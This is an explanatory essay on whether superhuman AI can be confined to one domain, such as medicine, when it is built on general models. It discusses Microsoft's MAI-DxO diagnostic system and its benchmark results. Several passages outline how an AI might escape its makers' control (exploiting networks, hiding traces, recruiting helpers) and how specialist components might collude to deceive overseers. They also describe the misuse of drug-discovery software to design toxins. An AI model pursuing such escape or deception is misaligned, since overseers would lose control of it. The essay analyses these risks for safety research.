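# Can superhuman AI be confined to one domain when it is built on a general model?

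## Microsoft's claim and the terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that performs far beyond human level. Most companies pursuing it aim for a general system that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. On 6 November 2025 Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division behind the Copilot assistant, announced a team to build systems that instead "tend towards the domain specific", as Mustafa Suleyman, the division's chief executive, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). A domain is a field of tasks, such as medical diagnosis. Much of Suleyman's case for safety depends on whether anyone can build an AI that is superhuman in one domain and weak in the rest. That is an open question, given that today's strongest medical, mathematical and coding systems are mostly general models put to one use.

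That case starts from a problem he does not claim to have solved, which is how to keep a general superintelligence safe. He distinguishes containing a system, which means securing and controlling it, from aligning it, which means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. A general superintelligence could learn how to learn, so it would keep improving. Its makers would therefore have to keep containing and aligning it indefinitely, and so would every other laboratory, start-up and government. No developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met "has a reassuring answer" on how to guarantee safety under those conditions. He argues that Microsoft's systems should pose less severe problems of alignment and containment because the company has in mind "a more focused series of domain specific superintelligences".

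The strength of Suleyman's safety claim varies between passages. At one point he promises all the benefits of science and invention without the "uncontrollable risks". Near the end he writes only of a "hope" that specialisation, together with "real restrictions on autonomy", can avoid some of the risks. In an article for the opinion site Project Syndicate that same month, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he called the approach "a safer path forward". The modest version deserves the attention. It claims only that the approach is safer, which could be true even if a medical superintelligence turned out to be quite dangerous.

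Microsoft had only just become free to try. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that its earlier contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all tasks) and capped the computation it could use to train a model. According to *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), which cites Reuters, the new team was to start with medical diagnosis, and Suleyman saw a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two to three years. Microsoft has kept the term, titling its October 2026 account of the diagnostic work *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

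Here, "superhuman" means better than the best human experts at the domain's tasks. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Outperforming general physicians does not by itself make the system superhuman in this sense.

"Domain" is even less precise. Suleyman lists three domains that inspire the company. The first is medicine, where he expects expert-level diagnosis and "highly capable planning and prediction" in clinics. The second is clean energy, which he says includes new materials, batteries, grid management, carbon removal and fusion. The third is an AI companion for everybody, which would tutor students, run errands, give emotional support and respond to creative ideas. Such a companion could need knowledge of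 almost any subject. Even the medical domain includes planning and prediction, which are useful almost anywhere. A developer who promises a narrow system therefore has to state its boundary before anyone can test it, and a boundary wide enough to include the companion would exclude very little.

### The argument as three premises

Suleyman moves from "domain specific" to "less severe" in one sentence. The step needs three premises, which he leaves unstated.

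1. Separability: a system can reach superhuman skill in one domain without comparable skill elsewhere.
2. Persistence: the limit holds once people use the system, attack it and train it further.
3. Risk reduction: a system with that limit is easier to align and contain than a general one.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Engineers might achieve separability by building a model that is excellent at diagnosis and very poor at everything else, then find that the limit does not persist because a week of extra training makes the model a capable programmer. Or the limit might hold, but the model could still be dangerous within medicine.

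Restricting autonomy is a separate safeguard from specialisation, though the essay does not distinguish them. Autonomy is what a system may do without asking, such as running programs, sending messages, ordering tests or changing its own training. A system can have great ability and little autonomy, like a general model that can only answer a doctor's questions. The opposite is also possible, as with a narrow trading program that has direct access to a market. If Microsoft's medical system proves safe, the restrictions on its autonomy might be the whole reason, and its record would then be no evidence about whether narrowness makes AI safe.

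Microsoft's other plans raise some doubt about both safeguards. Suleyman expected the team to produce frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence, in "a good year or two", according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. He added that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, and that Microsoft was pursuing it. That is hard to square with a promise of bounded autonomy. In September 2026 the company published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models, centred on human control and meant to guide development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. In the draft, Microsoft predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and ranks containing and aligning them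 among the greatest challenges humanity has faced, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). In December 2026 Suleyman told an audience that he expects models to exceed human performance on many or most digital office tasks by 2028 at the latest, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. These forecasts concern general systems, so Microsoft is evidently preparing for those as well as domain-specific ones.

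### How a general model comes to be general

The difficulty with separability comes from how developers build today's leading systems. Nearly all are foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Training has two stages.

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers begin with a neural network whose weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. They run enormous quantities of text through it: web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure nudges the weights so that the token which really came next becomes a little more probable. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N, the quantity to minimise is

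L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all positions t. L is large when the model gives low probability to what comes next. Researchers often report e^L instead, under the name perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

The formula doesn't refer to medicine or any other subject. The model uses the same weights to predict the text of a case report, a Python script and an argument about chess openings. A single sentence often draws on several fields. To predict the dose at the end of a case report, a model has to know some pharmacology, find the patient's weight three paragraphs earlier, multiply, and understand English fairly well. Pretraining on broad data therefore produces broad ability, even though no one specifies particular skills for the model to learn.

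In post-training, developers shape the pretrained model, mainly through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they continue the next-token procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as patient histories paired with physicians' diagnoses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Both methods adjust the weights set in pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes a general model on a hundred thousand diagnoses can expect it to get better at diagnosis, but only testing can show whether its ability to write code has stayed the same, declined or improved.

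Game-playing programs are narrow in a plainer sense. DeepMind, the laboratory that Suleyman co-founded, built AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. Its chess network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, searches millions of positions a second and scores them with a small neural network that its developers trained on chess positions. Both play chess far better than any human, but neither can take a medical question as input.

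These chess systems are narrow for two reasons: their input and output format can express only chess, and their training data contain only chess. An engineer can confirm both by reading the program, without running any tests. Reading the program can't show that a language model is narrow, because its format is text, which can carry any task that people can write down, and its training data come from a wide range of sources. AlphaZero's training method is not limited to chess. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and trained a separate network for each. Each network is limited to its own game, but anyone with the method and enough computers can train another network for another game.

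### Three senses of "narrow"

People call a medical AI narrow for quite different reasons, and one example is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a hospital installs a diagnostic assistant that returns a ranked list of diagnoses when a doctor enters symptoms and test results. Someone then asks it to write a program that searches the hospital's network for weak passwords.

If the assistant refuses to write the program, it is narrow in use. The underlying model may be able to write it, but the assistant's product, permissions or rules confine it to diagnosis. For example, it may have a standing instruction to discuss only patients, or a filter that blocks code. This kind of narrowness is the easiest to build, but also the easiest to bypass or remove. A cleverly worded request may get past the instruction, and an engineer with direct access to the model can leave out the filter.

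If the assistant tries and fails, it may be narrow in ability, meaning it performs poorly outside its domain however anyone prompts it. One bad answer to one plain request is weak evidence of this, since models often have skills that a particular phrasing does not bring out. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or training. To show narrowness in ability, a tester would have to supply worked examples, reference manuals and many attempts, and the assistant would still have to fail to write a working password program.

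Now suppose an engineer with a copy of the weights fine-tunes the assistant on programming exercises for a few days. If it still cannot write the program, it is durably narrow, meaning that its abilities stay narrow even after moderate further training on other domains. A sensible way to quantify "moderate" is to compare the cost of that training with the cost of getting an equally good programming model another way, such as training one from scratch. An assistant that learns to code for a hundredth of the cost of the alternative saves a misuser most of that cost. AlphaZero's chess network would save nothing, because an engineer who wanted code from it would have to replace its input, its output and nearly everything it had learned.

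How durable the limit must be depends on who or what might remove it. Narrowness in ability is enough against members of the public who can only type into a hosted service, because they cannot retrain the model. It is not enough against someone who steals the weights, and the developer's next update or the system's own self-improvement could also remove the limit. If Microsoft let a medical system choose its own further training, the system would remain medical only if it were durably narrow or if a rule restricted what training material it could choose.

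### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence for separability would be a model that beats the best specialists in a large, open-ended domain and still does badly elsewhere, even when testers try hard to draw out its other abilities. Chess engines show that this is possible in a game with complete rules and a fully visible board. Medicine has neither, and its cases are described in ordinary language. Evidence against separability would be a repeated finding that only broadly trained models reach the best performance in a domain, and that reducing their breadth also reduces their skill in that domain. The absence of superhuman specialists is weaker evidence than it seems, because one general model can serve many markets and companies have had little reason to build anything else. Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*,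 that it will be necessary to give up some capability so that people stay in control. It therefore matters a great deal how much capability is lost, and whether the loss affects medical skill or only other skills. Suleyman also concedes that less safe systems may develop faster, so a large loss would be hard for one company to accept alone.

Anyone testing separability also has to decide how much skill outside the intended domain is too much. A diagnostic model that codes as well as an average professional is far from superhuman at code, but it could still write the password program. The level that matters for safety is the one at which a skill becomes dangerous, which may be well below the model's level in medicine.

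If someone can recover a missing skill with little effort, the claim that it stays missing is false for that model. A failed attempt supports the claim only to the extent that the attempt was a good one, so the useful results come from capable people who have the model's weights, money and time, and who report how much they spent. Nobody can yet read a language model's weights and certify that a skill is absent, as one can with a chess program.

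To show that limiting a system to one domain reduces risk, a developer has to consider particular harms. It could show that the system lacks the skills needed to break into computers, copy itself to another server or deceive the people who oversee it. But the system could still enable harm within its domain. Superhuman knowledge of infectious disease includes much of what someone would want to know in order to make a pathogen more dangerous. Suleyman also proposes a series of specialists, and software that passes each part of a problem to the right specialist might recreate something close to the general system he hopes to avoid. If a developer makes its medical specialist by training a general model and then restricting a copy, the general model still exists on the developer's servers, and somebody still has to contain it.

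## Theoretical arguments about separating one expertise from the rest

Whether anyone can build a system that is superhuman at medicine and weak at everything else depends partly on what general competence consists of. It may be a large collection of separate skills, each learned by practice, in which case an engineer could in principle build a system that reads X-rays but can't write programs or negotiate leases. Or it may be largely one method of learning and reasoning that people apply to different facts. A doctor with a puzzling patient thinks of several explanations, works out what each one predicts and orders the test that would tell them apart. A programmer hunting a bug does much the same. If this shared method is most of what makes an expert, a developer who raises it to a superhuman level for medicine also raises it for software, and the system could learn the facts it lacks from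 textbooks.

Hardly anyone defends either view in its pure form. The dispute is about how much of a system's ability is general, and whether the general part is in the training method or the trained model. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence, which engineers can separate. A general learning method can therefore produce a narrow product, as AlphaZero's single-game networks show. Keeping the product narrow becomes difficult when the trained model itself contains the general method and can reason through an unfamiliar subject during use.

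### The case for separate skills

Drexler's larger argument is that AI can become enormously capable without any single general agent. He starts from research and development, which is a set of tasks. As developers automate those tasks, they can more quickly build new AI "services", each with a bounded job such as translating text. Once some services can develop others, the whole collection can take on any job that a general AI could. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he remarks that the "C" provides the generality that the "G" stands for in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

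Drexler's argument allows specialist systems to know about more than their own field, and he expects that they will. His example is machine translation. Turning text in one language into text in another is a well-bounded task, but to do it as well as a person, a system would need to understand sport, cultural references, technical subjects and human motives. Google had trained one network with 278 million parameters on twelve language pairs, and it performed reasonably close to the best systems built for a single pair. Drexler expects learning to be shared between subjects too, so that a module for translating chemistry textbooks would gain from models trained on mathematics. He predicts that developers will divide expertise without hard boundaries, and that they will do so for efficiency, "not to restrict the capabilities of any part".

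Drexler grants that tight limits on knowledge could restrict what a component can do, and that this might help safety. But in his translation example, the safety comes from the task. In this report's terms, his services are narrow in use, and some may also be narrow in ability because their makers trained them on only one kind of output. Services that are narrow in ability have become less common since 2019. General language models now translate, write code and answer medical questions with one set of weights.

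Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, defend specialists more directly. Their slogan is that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different AIs. One support for it is a theorem by Wolpert and Macready known as "no free lunch". In simplified form, for any two learning algorithms A and B,

Σ_f (performance of A on f) = Σ_f (performance of B on f),

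where the sum runs over every possible problem f. Any advantage A has on some problems, it pays for on others. Goldfeder and colleagues add a resource argument: if a developer spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each falls towards zero.

The theorem is true but has little to do with medicine. Most of the problems in that sum have no pattern, so past cases don't help with the next one. Medicine, law and programming belong to a tiny and unusual subset. They share language, arithmetic, and the fact that causes come before effects, and an algorithm can do well on all of them by doing worse on problems nobody will ever pose. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at every possible problem, which is much more than a general model has to be.

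Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument in "negative transfer". When two tasks compete for a network's capacity, or push its weights in opposite directions, training on both can make it worse at each. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains by focusing on one scientific task. They also cite large models that send each input to a specialised subset of their weights, as a sign that even general systems specialise internally. But they accept that tasks with a common structure can help one another, so whether training on other subjects makes a model better or worse at medicine has to be tested by experiment.

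### Efficient specialists and incapable ones

Even if specialists are more efficient, it doesn't follow that they lack other abilities. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between medical training and everything else. Specialists are more efficient if medical skill is highest when little or no computation goes to everything else. Separability depends instead on how much non-medical skill the resulting model has. Even a model trained only on medicine could have a lot of it, if learning medicine builds mechanisms that other subjects also use. The amount also depends on the total computation, because a very large specialist may pick up more incidental skill than a small generalist has in total.

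The best value of e may not be near zero either. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a developer who spends half a computing budget on general pretraining and half on a narrower range of tasks. He expects the result to be superhuman narrow capability "backstopped by near-human general intelligence". Such a system is a specialist by the efficiency standard, but it could probably also write the password program.

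Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is even further from a narrow system. They define it as intelligence that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. To speed up learning, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data, because a system that has to specialise in many things needs generic knowledge. They also want it to have a world model, an internal simulation that it can use to plan. A medical system built this way might start out knowing little about computer security and learn a great deal about it within days, so it could not be relied on to stay narrow.

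Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even people are not general. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, yet any good chess program beats him easily, so in their view he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have finite amounts of all three. This dispute matters little for safety, because a system as general as a clever and adaptable person would be general enough to worry whoever has to contain it, even if it could solve only a limited share of all possible problems.

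### Small experts and a dispatcher

Some academics also defend the idea of "domain-specific superintelligence." In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small language models that are each superhuman in one field. A large part of their case is that running a huge general model for every query uses a lot of energy. They also argue that today's models reason deeply only in areas such as mathematics and coding, where people had already written down precise concepts and rules. In other fields, they say, training on the field's texts often teaches a model little more than vocabulary and facts.

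As a remedy, they propose that developers first make the structure of a field explicit, for example as a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by stated relations (this drug inhibits that enzyme). Software then follows paths through the graph to generate practice problems with answers it can check. A small model, of perhaps 3 to 32 billion adjustable numbers, trains on those problems. An orchestrator, another small but general-purpose model, splits up each query and sends the parts to the right expert models. Parts of a question about a new drug might go to a biochemistry model and a legal one.

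Belova and colleagues cite analyses in which an undivided network needs more examples as the number of relevant inputs grows, whereas a network of sparsely connected modules can sometimes learn from a constant number. This happens when the modules match the way the task divides. Separability therefore depends partly on the domain, and it is not obvious that medicine divides neatly. The curriculum raises a further doubt because Belova and colleagues want it to teach a model to combine known concepts into new solutions. If the model learns to combine concepts in general, and not only medical ones, the medical exercises will have trained a much broader ability.

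### Skills that need practice

A different argument for separability comes from the way current models acquire skills. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. His premise is that neither humans nor machines get good at most things without practising them. He cites the uneven record of language models, which have passed law exams but are not close to practising law. He also describes how developers extend their models by reinforcement learning. According to one supplier of training environments, an engineer may spend a week building an environment to fix a single observed failure.

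Reed argues that most jobs lack the data a model would need to practice them. The internet has a lot of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but almost no records of the steps people took while doing it. He compares learning from this writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help without examples to learn from. If developers simulate a task without access to the real one, they can't tell whether a model is improving at the real task. Even in software, where work is comparatively easy to check, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real programs.

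If Reed is right, a laboratory that gave its model superb practice in medicine and nothing else would get a superb doctor and a mediocre negotiator. His argument supports separability at the highest levels of skill, but much less for the ordinary competence that a model picks up in pretraining. The main exception he allows is programming, which is among the skills that someone containing a medical system would most like it to lack. Code is text, so the internet contains the work itself as well as commentary on it, and a model can learn to program by predicting that text.

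A reader of Reed's essay objected that ability doesn't necessarily grow smoothly with practice. Researchers have seen small networks memorise their training examples for a long time and then suddenly learn the general rule, which they call grokking. A broader version of this could turn many separate skills into a general one at some threshold. Nobody knows whether large models have such a threshold or where it would be, so the objection mainly shows that smooth growth so far doesn't guarantee smooth growth in the future.

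### The case for one method

In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo drew the distinction that best captures the opposing case, between task-based and generalisation-based approaches to building AI. In a task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. He compared this to electricity, a general technology for which engineers still had to design every appliance. In a generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on what it learned elsewhere, as people do and as language models had begun to do. Ngo thought the task-based approach could achieve a lot where data are plentiful. He expected the generalisation-based approach to be necessary for work like running a large company, which combines many skills over years and offers few chances to practise.

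Ngo and Reed agree that practice data is scarce but draw opposite conclusions. Reed thinks the skill will be missing until somebody collects the data. Ngo thinks any system that acquires the skill will have done so by generalising, and so will probably have acquired other skills the same way. Ngo's view is more worrying for a medical superintelligence, because practice data is also scarce in the hardest parts of medicine. Hospital records, for example, show what happened to a patient under the treatment she received, but not what would have happened under the alternatives.

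Planning gives a second reason to expect breadth. To choose between plans, a system has to predict where each one leads. The rules of chess determine every possible consequence of a move, so a chess planner can be excellent and know nothing else. In an open world, an action's consequences spread to whatever is nearby, and a planner that cannot represent some part of the world will make plans that fail there. Aguirre notes in Keep The Future Human that driving is a nominally narrow task which fairly small systems can do with fair reliability, but that driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the real world. In his account, the last increment of performance requires the breadth. A superhuman doctor would need that last increment in almost all of its work, and so would need broad knowledge too.

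### How wide medicine is

A diagnostic system has to understand language before it can apply medical knowledge. Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital short of breath, with her daughter translating and a referral letter full of abbreviations. The system has to decipher the abbreviations, recognise that "tight" may mean pain or breathlessness, and notice that the daughter has summarised a long answer in four words.

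Then it needs statistics. Suppose 2% of patients like her have a blood clot in the lung, and a test detects 90% of clots but gives a false alarm in 5% of people without one. Among 1,000 such patients, 20 have a clot and 18 of them test positive. Of the other 980, 49 also test positive. Her chance of a clot after a positive test is 18/(18 + 49), or about 27%. The calculation is the same for a faulty aircraft part or a fraudulent payment, and a model that has properly learned it for clots may well have learned it for those too.

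If she has a clot, she needs a drug that slows clotting, and the dose may depend on how fast her kidneys clear it and on what else she takes. That is chemistry and physiology. The plan will also fail if she stops taking the tablets. She may live alone, forget things, drink more than she admits or distrust the hospital. In symbols, the system should choose the plan π that maximises

Σ_o P(o | patient, π) · V(o),

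where o runs over the possible outcomes and V(o) is the value she puts on each. Her behaviour affects the probabilities P, and V is a matter of what she wants from the rest of her life. A system that estimates both well has a fairly good model of a person, including what she hides and what would persuade her.

Hard medical cases require even broader knowledge. A persistent cough can come from the pigeons a patient keeps, or from dust at a job he left long ago. To beat the best specialists, an AI would have to catch such clues more often than they do, and no one can list in advance which facts will matter.

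This point can be overstated, because medicine needs many facts from other fields only at a shallow depth. A doctor may need to know that pigeons shed dust which inflames lungs, but not how to breed pigeons. Medicine also hardly needs programming. Developers can divide medicine into smaller tasks, too. A system that lists the findings in a chest X-ray doesn't need to hold a conversation or understand the patient's motives. Keep The Future Human is probably right that developers could train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task. But Suleyman's description of the medical domain includes planning and prediction in clinics, which is the hardest part to divide into discrete tasks.

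### Fencing off the dangerous subjects

If the useful subjects are too wide-ranging to confine a model to them, a developer might try to exclude the dangerous ones instead. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described such a scheme, called STEM AI, in 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a network computes, to check that its computations did not involve anything outside those subjects. The scheme is meant to keep the model from learning about people, because a model with no detailed understanding of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking the humans in charge of it.

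Hubinger didn't think the sandbox would make the model's goals good. He expected that STEM systems at the limit of capability would tend to develop aims that conflict with ours. He hoped that leaving people out of what the model considers would make it easier to prevent such aims, because a model that represents agents such as humans may be more inclined to become an agent itself. He also saw that the confinement could fail, because a model that only considers engineering problems might build another model that isn't limited to them.

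The proposal works very well for some of medicine. Protein folding is one of Hubinger's examples of a problem that needs no knowledge of people, and designing a molecule to block an enzyme is similar. The proposal doesn't work for the woman with the clot, because her treatment depends on what she will do, and it would rule out psychiatry altogether. So a developer who wants to exclude human behaviour can build a superhuman medicinal chemist but probably not a superhuman physician.

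The boundary also protects against only one sort of harm. A STEM system might be very bad at deception and still know a great deal about toxins, since toxicology is an abstract science by this definition. To prevent misuse, a developer would have to remove parts of chemistry and biology that are closely related to what medicine needs. The developer of a medical system therefore has strong reasons to include knowledge of both people and poisons. There is least reason to include computer security, which may be the easiest dangerous subject to leave out. A developer who leaves a subject off the training list also has to make sure that the finished model lacks that knowledge.

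### Whether a narrow system is a safer one

Aguirre and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, have made the most developed case that a system really limited to one domain, if someone built one, would be easier to control. They describe AI by its intelligence, generality and autonomy, and argue that the danger lies in systems where all three are high. Aguirre's examples of the least troubling systems have only one: an auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, is very good at one game. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, Tegmark counts systems with one or two of the properties, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, as controllable tools. He argues that such tools can deliver the benefits people want from AI in medicine and science.

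To escape its makers' control, a system might need to find a flaw in a computer network, obtain money, hide its traces and persuade somebody to help. These tasks have little in common, so a system without breadth should get stuck at one of them. A system without autonomy has no opportunity to begin. Blocking any one step is enough to prevent escape, so narrowness can help even if it is imperfect.

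A human accomplice or another program could supply the missing skill, though. Aguirre warns that pushing any one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and he doubts that an extremely general and capable system could be kept from becoming autonomous. His scheme is also a matter of degree, and he says that systems with two of the properties are riskier and will take major efforts to manage. A medical superintelligence that only advises doctors would have one property, as long as it stayed limited to medicine. If it could order tests and adjust drugs without asking, it would have two.

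Even an AI that remains under human control can be dangerous if people misuse it. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked on drug-discovery software, reported that such a program could be used to propose highly toxic compounds. The program was narrow and had no plans of its own. The knowledge that helps software avoid toxic compounds can also help a person find them, so restricting an AI to drug discovery would not prevent this misuse.

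Aguirre concedes the point and treats it as a separate problem. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and a general superintelligence to a pet tiger. Both can kill, but only the tiger has to be prevented from deciding to. With a dangerous tool, the adversary is a person, whom laws and access controls can restrain. One can add that a general model with the same knowledge of chemistry would allow the same misuse and many others, so the specialist is still safer, all else being equal. Its developer also has fewer misuses to anticipate.

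Belova and colleagues favor small expert models mainly because they are efficient enough to run on a smartphone. But anyone who owned the phone would then have the model's weights. Aguirre argues that once developers release a powerful system for general use and modification, people can probably remove its safeguards, and he calls for strong restrictions on what developers publish. A large general model that stays on a guarded server could therefore be harder to misuse than a small chemistry model that anyone can copy.

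The other objection is that narrow systems can combine into a general one. Drexler's services are designed to be a general intelligence collectively. Belova and colleagues expect their societies of experts to approach the breadth of AGI as the library grows. If a coordinator can call on systems that are superhuman at chemistry, programming and negotiation, it makes little difference to an opponent that each system lacks knowledge of the others' work.

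Drexler replies that how the parts are connected matters a great deal. A system of many components need not pursue any single goal, and its builders can make it hard for the components to collude. They can have several systems propose answers and others criticise them, with rewards that set them against one another. They can also give each component only the information its task requires and wipe its memory between problems. Any one critic could then expose a deception, so adding more untrusted components may make the whole safer. Aguirre likewise favours composite systems whose parts exchange messages that people can read. In his version, only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, and people remain in strict control of it. He defines control to mean that any autonomous part comes with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

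These are good arguments against a conspiracy of specialists, but they are weaker when applied to the coordinator. Someone or something has to divide a large problem into parts, decide which answers to trust and work out what to do next, and in an open world this task requires the broadest understanding. Belova and colleagues describe their small, general-purpose orchestrator as a router. If it only routes, the society may struggle with problems that nobody has already broken into medical and legal pieces. If it can plan across all its experts' fields, the builders have made a general system that uses the experts as tools. A person could coordinate instead, at human speed. Aguirre would accept the slower pace, but a company whose competitors had automated the job would find it harder to accept.

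## Microsoft's diagnostic system and the models beneath it

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), also has a coordinator, but the experts it coordinates are all one general model playing different roles. The orchestrator is ordinary software that leads a language model through a fixed procedure without changing its weights. Microsoft presents the system as progress towards medical superintelligence. It has tested the model with and without the orchestrator, so we can see roughly how much of the system's skill comes from the orchestrator, the medical part.

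### The benchmark

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), a test of medical AI that resembles a consultation more closely than earlier tests did. Most of those gave a model the whole case at once and often asked it to pick from a list of answers. SDBench uses 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025 in a New England Journal of Medicine series known for hard diagnoses. A few of the diagnoses are common illnesses, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, while others are very rare, such as a tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn.

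The diagnostician, who may be a physician or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever and low blood oxygen. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A second language model, the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini in the 2025 study), holds the full case file and answers each request. It gives out only what a doctor would learn from that question or test, rejects vague requests such as "blood work", and does not interpret results. Many requests are for tests that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper answered these with "Not Available", but that revealed to the diagnostician that its line of inquiry was wrong, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent realistic results that fit the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed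 508 of its answers flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

A third model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The judge was OpenAI's o3, which the best diagnostic system also used, so o3 was grading its own diagnoses. Nori and colleagues checked this by having physicians grade 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human doctors. Agreement between the physicians and the judge was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors', on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed on only five diagnoses, and in four the physicians thought the judge had been too strict.

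The benchmark also adds up costs. Each visit, in which the diagnostician can ask any number of questions, costs $300. Software matches each test to a standard American billing code and looks up its price at a large US health system. Without this cost measure, a system could raise its score by ordering every available test.

### A panel made from one model

MAI-DxO has the underlying model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and revises their probabilities after each finding. The rule for doing so is Bayes' theorem, which for a disease d and a new finding f gives

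P(d | f) = P(f | d) · P(d) / P(f).

A disease moves up the list if it makes the finding more likely than the other diseases do. The orchestrator prompts the model to reason this way but doesn't do the calculation itself, so the quality of the probabilities depends on the model's existing knowledge.

Dr. Test-Chooser chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between the most likely conditions. Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it. Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would add little, while Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. Operators can add a budget, which lets the panel see estimated prices and cancel tests. They can also run several panels on the same case and have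 a final panel choose among their answers.

One of Nori and colleagues' cases shows what the orchestrator adds. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. With the orchestrator, the same model considered in the first round that he might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked him about sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, for a total of $795. The orchestrator got o3 to use information already in the model, that hand sanitiser contains alcohol and that a patient in withdrawal might drink it, early enough to make the diagnosis.

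### The June 2025 results

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians used the same text interface as the AI and could not consult search engines, reference works or language models. They completed an average of 36 cases each and spent about 12 minutes on each case.

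| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with orchestrator and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with orchestrator, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases, so the mismatch doesn't exaggerate their performance relative to the physicians'. That pattern also makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, because the journal published most of those 56 cases after the models' training data ended.

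Microsoft's announcement, King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, led with the 85% and the comparison with doctors. To see where the advantage came from, one can split it into two parts:

(system − physicians) = (model alone − physicians) + (system − model alone).

The version with one panel and no budget had an accuracy advantage of 62.0 percentage points. The general model alone, with a short prompt explaining how to ask questions and order tests, accounted for 58.7 of those points, or about 95%. The orchestrator's 3.3 points were not statistically significant, although the 6.9 points from using several panels were.

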